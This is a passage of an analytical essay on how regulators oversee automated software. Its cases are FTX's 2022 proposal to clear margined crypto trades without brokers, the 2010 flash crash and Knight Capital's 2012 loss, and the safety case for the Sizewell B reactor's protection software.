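CME also objected to the loss of the brokers' money. Brokers across the industry held over $173 billion that could absorb customers' defaults, while FTX's fund was $250 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the industry's money would not have disappeared if one crypto clearinghouse operated without brokers. The loss would have mattered more if the model had spread, and CME noted that FTX had spoken publicly of extending it to other kinds of derivatives.

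The size of the fund was a harder problem. FTX proposed to hold enough to survive the default of its largest customer, or of its two or three largest if the biggest accounts made up less than 10 percent of all initial margin. This kind of rule suits a clearinghouse with a few dozen large members. CME had 56 clearing members for its main products, while FTX had reported about 1.2 million users. With so many small accounts, the danger is that a single fall in price wipes out many of them at once, and the size of the three largest accounts is a poor measure of that risk. CME calculated that FTX would need to cover its 27 largest customers to match CME's own standard, but this would still measure only the largest accounts.

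FTX did not name its backstop providers, so it was unclear who would profit when accounts failed. CME pointed out that Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same owners as FTX, already played a large part in managing liquidations in offshore crypto markets. Allen, Reiners and Clements also raised the possibility that Alameda would be a provider. If Alameda received customers' remaining margin from failed accounts, FTX's owners would gain from failures, and FTX would also set the margin levels that determined how often accounts failed. The professors suggested giving retail customers a reasonable time to meet margin requirements.

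Brokers already used software to close customers' accounts automatically, so the contrast between human brokers and software was less sharp than either side made it sound. CME noted in passing that its exchanges had disciplined Saxo Bank in 2017 and Interactive Brokers in 2020 because such programs had disrupted its markets. But when a broker's software went wrong, the exchange had a reason to complain and a separate firm to punish.

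### What the CFTC could have checked

The CFTC could check much of the application without software engineers. Officials could confirm with a bank that the $250 million existed, demand the names of the backstop providers, and read the contracts. Lawyers could decide whether the statute allowed clearing without brokers.

Other parts called for technical skill that an agency could hire or borrow. Engineers could have run the liquidation software on prices from March 2020 and counted the accounts that ended below zero. That month, bitcoin fell below $4,000 on the exchange BitMEX, a week after trading at $10,000. The engineers could also have asked for FTX's records of liquidations on its offshore exchange. They would have needed the formula for setting margin too, and CME complained that the public filing gave no details of it. A one-time test would not have been enough, because FTX could change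 the software later.

The hardest question was whether anyone would buy in a crash. That depends on what thousands of other traders and their programs do, so the answer could not be found in FTX's code. The CFTC seems to have understood this. In its request for comment, it asked whether automatic sales might cascade and what data it should use to judge whether there would be enough buyers. FTX could not have known the answer either, so this differs from a case where the firm understands its product and the agency doesn't. Even a regulator with excellent programmers would have had to make a judgment about markets, which the CFTC had long experience with.

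The agency also drew on outsiders' knowledge. Its staff held a roundtable on 25 May 2022. According to FIA's *CFTC roundtable on non-intermediation focuses on FCM benefits and default waterfalls* (2022), an account by the futures industry's trade association, it lasted more than six hours and included clearinghouses, brokers, traders, farming interests and academics. Many participants had money at stake, but rivals have a strong reason to look for faults, and CME found an important one in the ownership of Alameda without seeing any code. However, rivals may stop looking for faults once the agency has made its decision, while the software keeps changing.

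### The collapse of FTX

The CFTC never ruled on the application. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and withdrew its request the same month. The agency didn't abdicate authority in Allen's sense, because it never gave permission.

FTX failed because of fraud. Its international exchange let Alameda take billions of dollars of customers' deposits, and a jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in November 2023. This does not show that automatic liquidation is dangerous, since a traditional broker can also steal from its customers.

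Former executives testified that they had written an exception into the code of FTX's international exchange that let Alameda's account go deeply negative without being liquidated. FTX had told the public that its system liquidated accounts automatically before they could owe money, which was false for Alameda, its most important customer. In August 2022, Allen had asked who would verify that FTX's code matched its proposal. The exception was on a different platform from the one FTX had proposed to the CFTC, but it is a clear example of why someone needs to ask that question.

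Testing an ordinary account would not have revealed the exception, because ordinary accounts worked as FTX promised. An engineer searching the code for special treatment might have found it, as might an accountant with a full list of balances, because Alameda's balance was negative by billions of dollars. For fraud of this kind, complete records may be more useful to a regulator than understanding the program, if the regulator can get them. The CFTC did not supervise the international exchange, which was based in the Bahamas.

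LedgerX had to hold the full value of its customers' possible losses, and it stayed out of its parent's bankruptcy with its customers' assets intact. Even so, the episode embarrassed the agency. In remarks published by the CFTC (2023), a dissenting commissioner called it a mistake to have approved LedgerX and another clearinghouse to offer fully collateralized contracts directly to retail customers before analyzing the risks. On this view, the agency had given up some of its authority before FTX asked to add margin.

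### A large test in October 2025

Crypto exchanges outside the CFTC's reach kept using systems like the one FTX had proposed. They faced a severe test on 10 October 2025, when President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and crypto prices fell sharply within hours. Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of leveraged positions in a day, then the largest total on record. That figure counts the full size of the positions, so customers lost less. The amount liquidated was probably higher than reported, because some exchanges publish only part of their liquidations.

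Most of these positions were perpetual futures, which work like ordinary futures but never expire. When an account ran short of margin, software sold the position on the order book. The sales pushed prices down further and left other accounts short, as CME had warned in 2022. Many smaller tokens fell by more than half before recovering some of the loss.

When the software couldn't find enough buyers, several exchanges turned to auto-deleveraging, which closes winning customers' positions at a price the exchange sets in order to eliminate the losing side's debts. FTX had proposed something very similar: assigning failing positions to customers with large opposing ones. The winning customer usually keeps a profit but loses the position, which is a problem if it offset a risk elsewhere. For example, a trader who owns one token might bet against another as protection. If the exchange closes that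 bet halfway through a crash, the trader still owns the falling token but no longer has the protection.

The best measurements come from Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain. Its liquidations that day totaled about $10 billion, the most of any exchange, though partly because its records are complete. It closed about $2.1 billion of positions through auto-deleveraging in roughly 12 minutes, too fast for a regulator or Hyperliquid's own staff to review each decision.

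Defenders of these systems argued that the markets had coped. Hyperliquid kept running and was left with no unpaid debts. No major exchange failed, and the damage did not spread to banks. A clearinghouse is meant to ensure that the clearing system survives, and by that standard this was a success. The outcome also counts against the prediction by Allen and her co-authors that forced selling could spread to broader financial markets, although crypto was still small compared with those markets and a larger crash might turn out differently.

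Customers could reasonably disagree, since the exchanges stayed solvent partly by taking positions away from people who had done nothing wrong. Some of the liquidations also rested on bad prices. Binance valued certain tokens posted as collateral at the prices on its own order book, where they had briefly collapsed, and it later paid about $283 million in compensation. An engineer reviewing the system beforehand could well have asked where its prices came from. Supervisory expertise might therefore catch this sort of fault, though probably not the shortage of buyers.

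The comparison with FTX's plan is imperfect, partly because offshore customers could borrow far more. On Hyperliquid, one dollar of margin could support up to 40 dollars of bitcoin contracts, compared with five dollars in FTX's illustration, so a much smaller fall in price was enough to start the selling. But FTX wanted to run its system inside the regulated American market and hoped to expand beyond crypto, where a cascade could have hurt people who had never chosen to trade with borrowed money.

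### Limiting the software in 2026

In October 2026 the CFTC took up leverage again and opened a consultation on retail crypto trades that involve margin or financing. *CFTC makes its biggest move yet to bring offshore crypto trading back* (Adejumo, 2026) describes a voluntary federal regime built on existing commodities law. The agency's chair, Michael Selig, raised the possibility that exchanges would help set margin methods, according to *CFTC Weighs Retail Crypto Margin Rules With Exchange Role Unsettled* (EconoTimes, 2026). The agency is taking comments until 14 December.

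On 3 December 2026 the CFTC made a more cautious proposal on derivatives clearing, in release 9333-26. It cited the growth of retail trading, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026). The proposed rule, "Regulation Customer Protection & Identification", would replace conditions that the agency had been writing into each clearinghouse's registration order. Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026) gives the main terms. A clearinghouse would have to hold enough to cover the maximum possible loss on any position it clears directly for a customer, and could not lend to that customer. Retail customers could still be members of the clearinghouse, but they would have to trade through a broker, which would sign them up and explain the risks. The clearinghouse could not use one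 member's property to cover another's losses.

If the agency adopts the rule, FTX's plan will be impossible in its original form. The customer in the worked example would have to deposit $40,000 instead of $8,000. The price could fall to zero without the account running short, so liquidation software would be unnecessary. The CFTC would need to know the largest possible loss on each contract and whether the clearinghouse holds that much, both of which an accountant can check. It would no longer need to know how the software behaves in a crash or who its backstop providers are.

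Allen recommended that agencies keep control by learning to inspect software or by keeping a person in the loop. The CFTC instead proposes to leave the software alone and remove the decision that made it dangerous. An agency can do this with very little technical knowledge, and the limit still works when the firm updates its code. The proposal doesn't contradict Allen's claim, because nobody would be lending directly to retail customers, so the agency would not be letting software manage the risk of doing so.

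Under the limit, a customer needs five times as much money for the same position. This will rule out many of the people FTX said it wanted to serve, and some may go to offshore exchanges where the CFTC has less control than it would have had over FTX. Full funding also doesn't work for some contracts. A person who sells bitcoin futures can lose an unlimited amount if the price keeps rising, so either the contract must cap the loss or the seller must deposit the bitcoin itself.

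Full funding also does not prevent theft. A clearinghouse that holds every dollar its customers could lose has more to steal than one that holds a fifth of it. To guard against theft, the CFTC has to rely on rules about who holds the money and who owns the firm, which it can enforce with auditors and lawyers. Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rulemaking on Affiliations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed rules on affiliations between clearinghouses, exchanges and trading firms such as market makers.

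Margin trading would still be possible, because a clearinghouse could clear margined positions for brokers, and brokers could lend to their customers. Some of those brokers will use software to close accounts, as Saxo Bank and Interactive Brokers did. But a broker could lose its own capital if its program sells too late. The October consultation could reopen the matter. If the CFTC lets exchanges offer leverage to the public and choose their own margin methods, its staff will have to judge those methods and will face much the same questions they put to the public about FTX in 2022.

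## Stock trading: automation first, expertise afterwards

American stock trading became automated in many small steps over about thirty years, whereas FTX asked for one large permission and waited for an answer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading, approved some of those steps and let others happen. By 2010, on most estimates, high-frequency programs accounted for more than half of the shares traded, at speeds that Allen described as "impervious to human judgment and interference".

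The word "until" in Allen's claim implies that regulators regain authority once they have expertise. Stock trading is a good test because regulators have been trying to catch up since at least 2010, and the record shows what they lacked, when they got it, and whether expertise restored their authority.

### What regulators could see in 2010

For decades, brokers answered the SEC's questions about trades on forms printed on blue paper. In the late 1980s the SEC and the exchanges replaced the forms with an electronic version, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The electronic "blue sheets" cover only completed trades. They leave out orders that a trader placed, changed or cancelled, and high-frequency programs cancel most of the orders they place. Blue sheets therefore show almost no trace of spoofing, in which traders manipulate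 the price by placing large orders that they intend to cancel.

Some markets kept fuller records of orders, but each covered only part of the trading, and combining the records was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC called the data it relied on "outdated and inadequate" for overseeing such an automated market (Judge Brasher, *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2025).

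### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day because investors were nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company could have handed the sale to a broker or managed it by hand, but it used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explained.

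High-frequency firms bought contracts that afternoon, found few other buyers, and sold the contracts to one another. Their trading raised the volume, which usually indicates plenty of buyers, even though no more people wanted to own the contracts. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If the firms' trading raised the volume to 50,000, it would sell 4,500.

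Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-mini lost more than 5 percent. In the last 14 seconds, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

Individual stocks kept falling. Many trading firms' programs had paused because prices were moving so sharply, and staff were checking whether the data were real. Some sell orders therefore met only placeholder bids, which dealers had posted at absurdly low prices and never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40 a few minutes earlier, sold for one cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them.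 Most prices had recovered by 3:00. Brasher quoted an estimate that nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared within minutes.

No official intervened at the time. The SEC had the legal power to halt trading, but it is hard to see how anyone there could have understood the situation quickly enough to use it. The market-wide halts introduced after the 1987 crash did not trigger, because they required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index and it fell about 9 percent. An exchange's safeguard did work, and its designers did not need to understand any trader's code.

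### Disagreement about the cause

The SEC and the CFTC investigated together, and their staffs published preliminary findings after twelve days (SEC, 2010). Compliance Week reported that the staffs found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and that their 151-page report offered six working hypotheses and findings. The final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after an event that had lasted about half an hour. Much of the difficulty came from scattered records, which investigators had to translate into one format and could not reliably link without a common identifier.

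The final report traced the crash to the mutual fund company's algorithm and the lack of buyers. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, replied that the company's orders made up only 1.3 percent of that day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 percent while the algorithm was running. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the algorithm had mostly waited for buyers to accept its offers, and blamed high-frequency trading.

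In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. A whistleblower had found his trades in the futures data and alerted the CFTC. On the day of the crash, Sarao had used a program to place very large sell orders that he did not intend to fill. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his role in the crash remains doubtful because he had withdrawn the program's orders by about 2:40, before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

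The longest argument was therefore about the futures market, which had the best records because a single exchange held all of them. Poor data explains much of the five-month wait, but not why investigators missed Sarao, whose orders were in records the CFTC could obtain. To find him, they needed people who knew what spoofing by software looked like.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 a software error cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traced the error back nine years.

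Knight's order router divided each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg had previously done this job, with a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

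In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for retail orders. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges for customers whose orders had already been filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and sold about $3.15 billion that it did not own. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started on those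 as well.

The main rule Knight broke was the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. No SEC rule required Knight's code to be free of mistakes. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted stock piled up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading.

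If the $2 million limit had been connected, it would have stopped the router almost at once, because Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average. The account also held positions from other sources, so Knight might have needed a higher limit in practice, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in less than a minute. An examiner could have found the missing connection without knowing that Power Peg existed.

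The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year, though. Knight had assessed its own controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market, and it fixed only that problem. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that mentioned "processes" to comply with the rule but did not state, as the rule requires, that the controls themselves complied. The SEC examined the controls closely after the August 2012 loss. Knight paid $12 million to settle the resulting case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

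The Knight case therefore gives some support to both sides. The missing controls were simple enough for a regulator without programmers to understand, but a regulator that leaves firms to judge their own controls may find out too late that the controls don't work. The settlement required Knight to pay for an independent consultant to review its software development and controls, and the SEC's staff received the report.

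### Limits on orders, prices and exchanges

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Some brokers had been letting customers send unchecked orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name. Under the rule, the broker must check each order before it reaches the market and keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, so that a trading firm can't loosen them to trade faster. The broker must also review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Checks of this kind work whether a bad order comes from a bug, a typing mistake or a badly designed strategy.

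Price movements trigger trading halts. The SEC and the exchanges tightened the market-wide halts in 2013, so that a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends the day's trading. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day.

Individual stocks have price bands, known as limit up-limit down. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105. Such a band would have prevented anyone from selling Accenture for a cent. When quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes, which gives people time to look at what is happening.

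The third measure, Regulation SCI (for systems compliance and integrity), covers exchanges, clearinghouses and other shared infrastructure. The SEC adopted it in 2014 after a series of failures at exchanges. These organizations must have policies for testing and securing their systems, practice using their backups, and review their systems every year. They must tell the SEC immediately about a significant failure and normally follow up in writing within 24 hours. The SEC does not approve their code. The regulation does not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router. In 2023 the SEC proposed to extend it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

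### Building a view of the market

The SEC got its first modern view of trading in January 2013 from MIDAS, the Market Information Data Analytics System. MIDAS collects the data feeds that exchanges sell to traders, which include displayed orders and cancellations, with times recorded to the microsecond. It shows what happened to an order but not who placed it. The SEC hired Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm in New Jersey that had developed the technology for its own use, instead of building the system itself. This quickly gave the SEC expertise that would probably have taken it years to develop, but it had to rely on a firm from the industry it was trying to watch.

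To answer that question, the SEC proposed the consolidated audit trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a plan for the system in 2016. The exchanges, which had to build the system, first hired a company related to Tradeworx, then replaced that company in 2019 after long delays. They reported that the system was complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the proposal.

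Exchanges and brokers report each event in the life of an order, from the customer's instruction to the final trade or cancellation. A subsidiary of FINRA, the private body that polices brokers, links the reports into a chain. Each customer has a code, so an investigator can follow one person's orders through several brokers. SEC staff used the system to study the surge in GameStop shares in January 2021. They counted nearly 900,000 accounts trading the stock on one day, compared with fewer than 10,000 at the start of the month, a count that would have been very slow to produce from blue sheets.

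The audit trail helps officials explain a crash but not stop one, because firms send in their reports the next day. Investigators may also be unable to tell which firm acted first. Most firms must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official time, so two firms' clocks can differ by up to a tenth of a second, and a fast program can place and cancel many orders in that time.

### The audit trail's position in 2026

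The system costs far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was originally over $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million. One reason for the higher cost is that trading has grown. The system received 154 trillion reports in 2024, more than ten times the yearly number in the original plan.

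The dispute over who should pay went to court, and in July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the SEC's 2023 funding plan. Brasher, who wrote the opinion, found that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass all of their costs to brokers and had relied on outdated estimates. The court did not decide whether the audit trail itself was lawful. The SEC approved a new plan in March 2026. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes it as an interim arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. A trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that plan as well. In *American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit refused in July to suspend the plan while it considers the case.

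Privacy was the other main objection. Randall (2026) reported in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the head of the trade association called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In January 2026 the SEC permanently ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years. Investigators can still follow a customer's code, but they must ask the broker whose it is, partly through the same blue sheets they used in 2010.

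On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report directly to the agency or its contractor. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that 29 exchanges and associations would lose their role in governing the system, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

The SEC now relies on a system owned and run by the exchanges it regulates to see what is happening in the market. The proposal would end that reliance but make the SEC dependent on Congress, which could later cut the budget. SEC chair Paul Atkins said in August that the agency would look at whether it had the resources for the job (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*).

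### The fight over source code

In November 2015 the CFTC tried a more direct approach and proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which would have required many firms that trade futures by algorithm to register, test their programs and limit their orders. They would also have had to keep their source code in a repository and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena.

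Supporters argued that code was a business record like any other. Firms change their programs often, so the version that caused a disruption may no longer exist when investigators ask for it. Code can also help show what a trader intended. Weeks before the proposal, a jury had convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted a program that would act "like a decoy". But prosecutors had obtained that evidence under existing law, which suggested that the CFTC could manage without the new power.

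Opponents thought the code was too valuable to hand over so easily. A trading firm's program may be its most important asset, and a thief who copied it could use it or work out how to trade against it. The fear of a leak was reasonable, because in 2015 the US government had disclosed that hackers stole personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Opponents also wanted the regulator to still need a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court before it hands anything over.

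In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners to see the code. J. Christopher Giancarlo, the commissioner who voted against it, objected that a vote was no substitute for a subpoena. He became head of the CFTC two months later, and the agency never adopted the rule.

Both sides may have overestimated what the code would reveal. As with FTX's software, much of a trading program's effect depends on what other traders' programs do. The mutual fund company's algorithm in 2010 followed a one-sentence rule, and an official reading it would not have learned that high-frequency firms were about to pass contracts back and forth. The case for preserving code was stronger than the case for routinely inspecting it, because investigators can compare old code with a record of what happened.

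The CFTC formally withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and adopted three short principles in its place. They require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles do not cover source code. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, complaining that the principles required little that the exchanges were not already doing. The CFTC also gave up the proposal's registration and testing requirements, which did not involve access to source code.

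FINRA found a way to learn about stock-trading algorithms without collecting them. Since 2017, the people at its member firms who are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm have had to pass an exam and register as securities traders. They don't approve individual trades, so trading is still fully automated, but FINRA has a named person it can question or ban from the industry. That restores some of what Allen thought an agency loses when software replaces people.

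### Whether supervising the surroundings worked

Regulators ended up supervising mostly what surrounds the code: order limits, price bands, procedures for changing software, and records of what happened. The market-wide halts had their largest test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four separate days at the start of the pandemic. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes and then resumed in an orderly way. This shows that the halts work as designed, but not that prices would have fallen further without them.

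The price bands have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015 they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. A fund's price should follow the value of the shares it owns, but traders could not work out that value while some of those shares were paused, and many funds fell much further than their holdings. The bands are also software and can fail. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes them, apparently after an update, led to pauses in about 40 stocks, while Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares briefly appeared to have lost more than 99 percent of their value. Perrow's warning that safety devices can cause accidents applies here, although exchanges repaired the damage fairly easily by cancelling trades.

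Controls on orders have probably prevented some disasters, but the public seldom hears about the orders that brokers block. One exception came in May 2022 in London, where similar rules apply. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A limit that let that much through was plainly far too high.

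The SEC found the same weakness at Merrill Lynch, which paid $12.5 million in 2016 to settle charges that its ineffective controls had contributed to at least 15 small flash crashes. Merrill's limit for one stock was 5 million shares per order, 63 times the stock's daily volume of about 79,000 shares. An examiner needs to know something about markets, but not programming, to see that this limit is useless.

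On this evidence, Allen's "until" is partly right. Between 2010 and 2013, regulators recovered much of their power to contain damage, mainly through limits and halts that did not require them to understand trading programs. Recovering the ability to trace who did what took until 2024 and required much more technical skill. Regulators still cannot routinely inspect trading code, and have largely stopped trying. They therefore regained authority, in the sense of being able to prevent the worst consequences, before they regained most of the expertise. If authority means knowing what the software will do next, they have not regained it, and may never do so in a market where thousands of programs react to one another.

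The recovery may not last. Rules about controls do the most good when an agency enforces them before anything goes wrong. By the time Knight paid its $12 million penalty, it had already lost almost forty times as much. Hodgkins writes in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the current SEC puts fraud ahead of technical violations and that enforcement has fallen drastically. Missing controls on an order router are easy to dismiss as a technical violation until the router fails. If brokers come to expect no penalty for missing controls, the SEC could lose some of its authority over automated trading, even though its data and engineers are better than ever.

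## Nuclear reactors: the software that shuts down Sizewell B

Sizewell B is a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast in eastern England. If its reactor develops a fault, computers can shut it down without human approval. Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate demanded evidence beforehand, whereas American regulators let stock trading become automated and tried to understand it afterwards. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, a minister said the inspectorate would not let the owner, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until the inspectorate had approved the safety case for the whole protection system. A safety case is the full body of argument and evidence that a plant is safe enough.

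Sizewell B shows what it took to meet the kind of software standards Allen wanted for finance, and how much meeting them could prove.

### What the computers do

The computers make up the primary protection system. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists what they monitor, including the neutron flux (which shows how fast the chain reaction is running), the pressure, and the flow and temperature of the cooling water. If the readings cross a set limit, the system drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction, trips the turbines and starts extra cooling. This is full automation, because no operator has to approve the shutdown.

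Four separate channels take the readings, and it takes two of them to trigger an action (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). A single faulty sensor therefore can't shut down the reactor or stop the other channels from shutting it down.

The software has an easier job than FTX's would have had, because shutting down a reactor puts it in a safe state. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive and carries some risk, but much less risk than failing to shut down when something is wrong. FTX's software would have had no equally safe choice, since it would have hurt the customer by selling too early or the clearinghouse by selling too late.

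Virus Bulletin (1993), a computer security magazine, reported after a site visit that the software was stored permanently on memory chips. Operators could adjust calibrations but not add code, so the program that ran would be the one the inspectorate had assessed.

### Why software was a special problem

The government's nuclear safety advisers set up a study group on the subject in 1995. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), explains the difficulty by comparing software with a bridge. If a bridge survives a load of 10 tonnes, an engineer can usually assume that it will survive a smaller one, but a program that responds correctly to pressure readings of 150 and 152 might still fail at 151.

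Spare equipment doesn't solve the problem either. Sizewell B's four channels protect well against broken parts, since several parts seldom break at once. But all four run identical software, so a bug could disable them together. Software repairs can also introduce new bugs. Littlewood and colleagues recalled an American telephone company that thought a software change was too small to need testing. The change brought down long-distance service on the East Coast for several hours.

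The group did not think computers were generally more dangerous than older equipment. By 1991, protection computers in Canadian reactors had run for a combined 288 years, and all their failures had been safe ones, whereas about a quarter of the failures in the conventional parts of those systems had been potentially unsafe. But it was hard to show in advance that a new program would do as well.

The inspectorate therefore used its "special case procedure", which two of its inspectors described in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992). The procedure applied to equipment whose reliability nobody could establish by the usual methods. The owner had to argue from several kinds of evidence, so that a mistake in one would not ruin the whole case. The inspectorate published its requirements, and Hansard's *Sizewell B* lists the main ones as excellent production,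 an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing.

### How engineers checked the code

The American company Westinghouse supplied the software. The main standard for it was IEC 880, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 1986 for software in reactor safety systems. Programmers wrote most of the code in PL/M-86, an Intel language, following rules that kept the program easy to read and banned practices known to cause errors.

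A good process does not guarantee a good program, so Nuclear Electric also paid for an assessment that took about as much effort as Westinghouse had put into development. Welbourne, who had worked for NNC, an engineering company that helped with the assessment, described the main steps in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*. Assessors read the documents and the code, and traced each requirement to the part of the program that carried it out.

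The engineers also used a British tool called MALPAS for static analysis, which means studying a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work. For each piece of code, an analyst writes down what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterwards, and the tool helps check that the first always leads to the second. One condition might be that a channel votes for a shutdown whenever the pressure is above the limit. A successful check covers every possible input, which testing could not do. But it only shows that the code matches its specification, so it would not catch a wrong pressure limit in the specification itself.

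The next problem was the compiler, the program that translates what programmers write into instructions a chip can run. A compiler can have bugs, so correct source code might still produce a faulty system. Ward cited a method for showing that the contents of the chips were equivalent to the source code, which two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, had presented in 1992. Together, these checks covered every stage from the written requirements to the chips.

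Finally, they ran the system. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described a test rig built by Rolls-Royce and Associates, with tests planned for the second half of 1992. The rig fed simulated sensor readings into a representative set of the equipment. Each test simulated a possible accident with randomly chosen details, and engineers then checked whether the system had responded correctly.

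Welbourne put the total effort at 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code. That is about two lines per person per working day. He did not report how many faults the assessors found, so it is hard to judge what the effort achieved. Littlewood and colleagues urged the organizations involved to record their experience while people still remembered it. They mentioned evidence from Sizewell that experts can be very good at finding faults just by reading code, although other methods catch faults that readers miss.

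It is also unclear whether the assessment delayed the reactor. In 1990 Nuclear Electric planned to load fuel in December 1993. The reactor began generating electricity in February 1995, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025), which has since replaced the inspectorate. A new reactor needs months of tests after fuel loading, so the delay was shorter than the gap between those dates, and a project of this size could have run late for many other reasons.

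Nuclear Electric and its contractors did most of the checking. The inspectorate had to know what evidence to ask for and how to judge the answers, and it could hire private specialists for particular questions. That still takes expertise, but much less than 250 person-years of it. Sizewell B fits Allen's claim, because the expertise came before the permission and the inspectorate kept its authority. It also suggests that an agency can make the applicant do most of the work, as long as the agency can recognize bad work and is willing to refuse permission.

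### How many tests are enough

Engineers call each occasion on which a protection system has to act a demand. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands. It will pass n random tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 1,000, the system has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so 1,000 successes are fairly weak evidence that it is any better than that. To be confident at level C that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough tests to push this chance down to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

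n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 99 percent confidence, C is 0.99. The times below are based on about five minutes per test, the figure Littlewood and colleagues reported for Sizewell B.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at five minutes per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 16 days |
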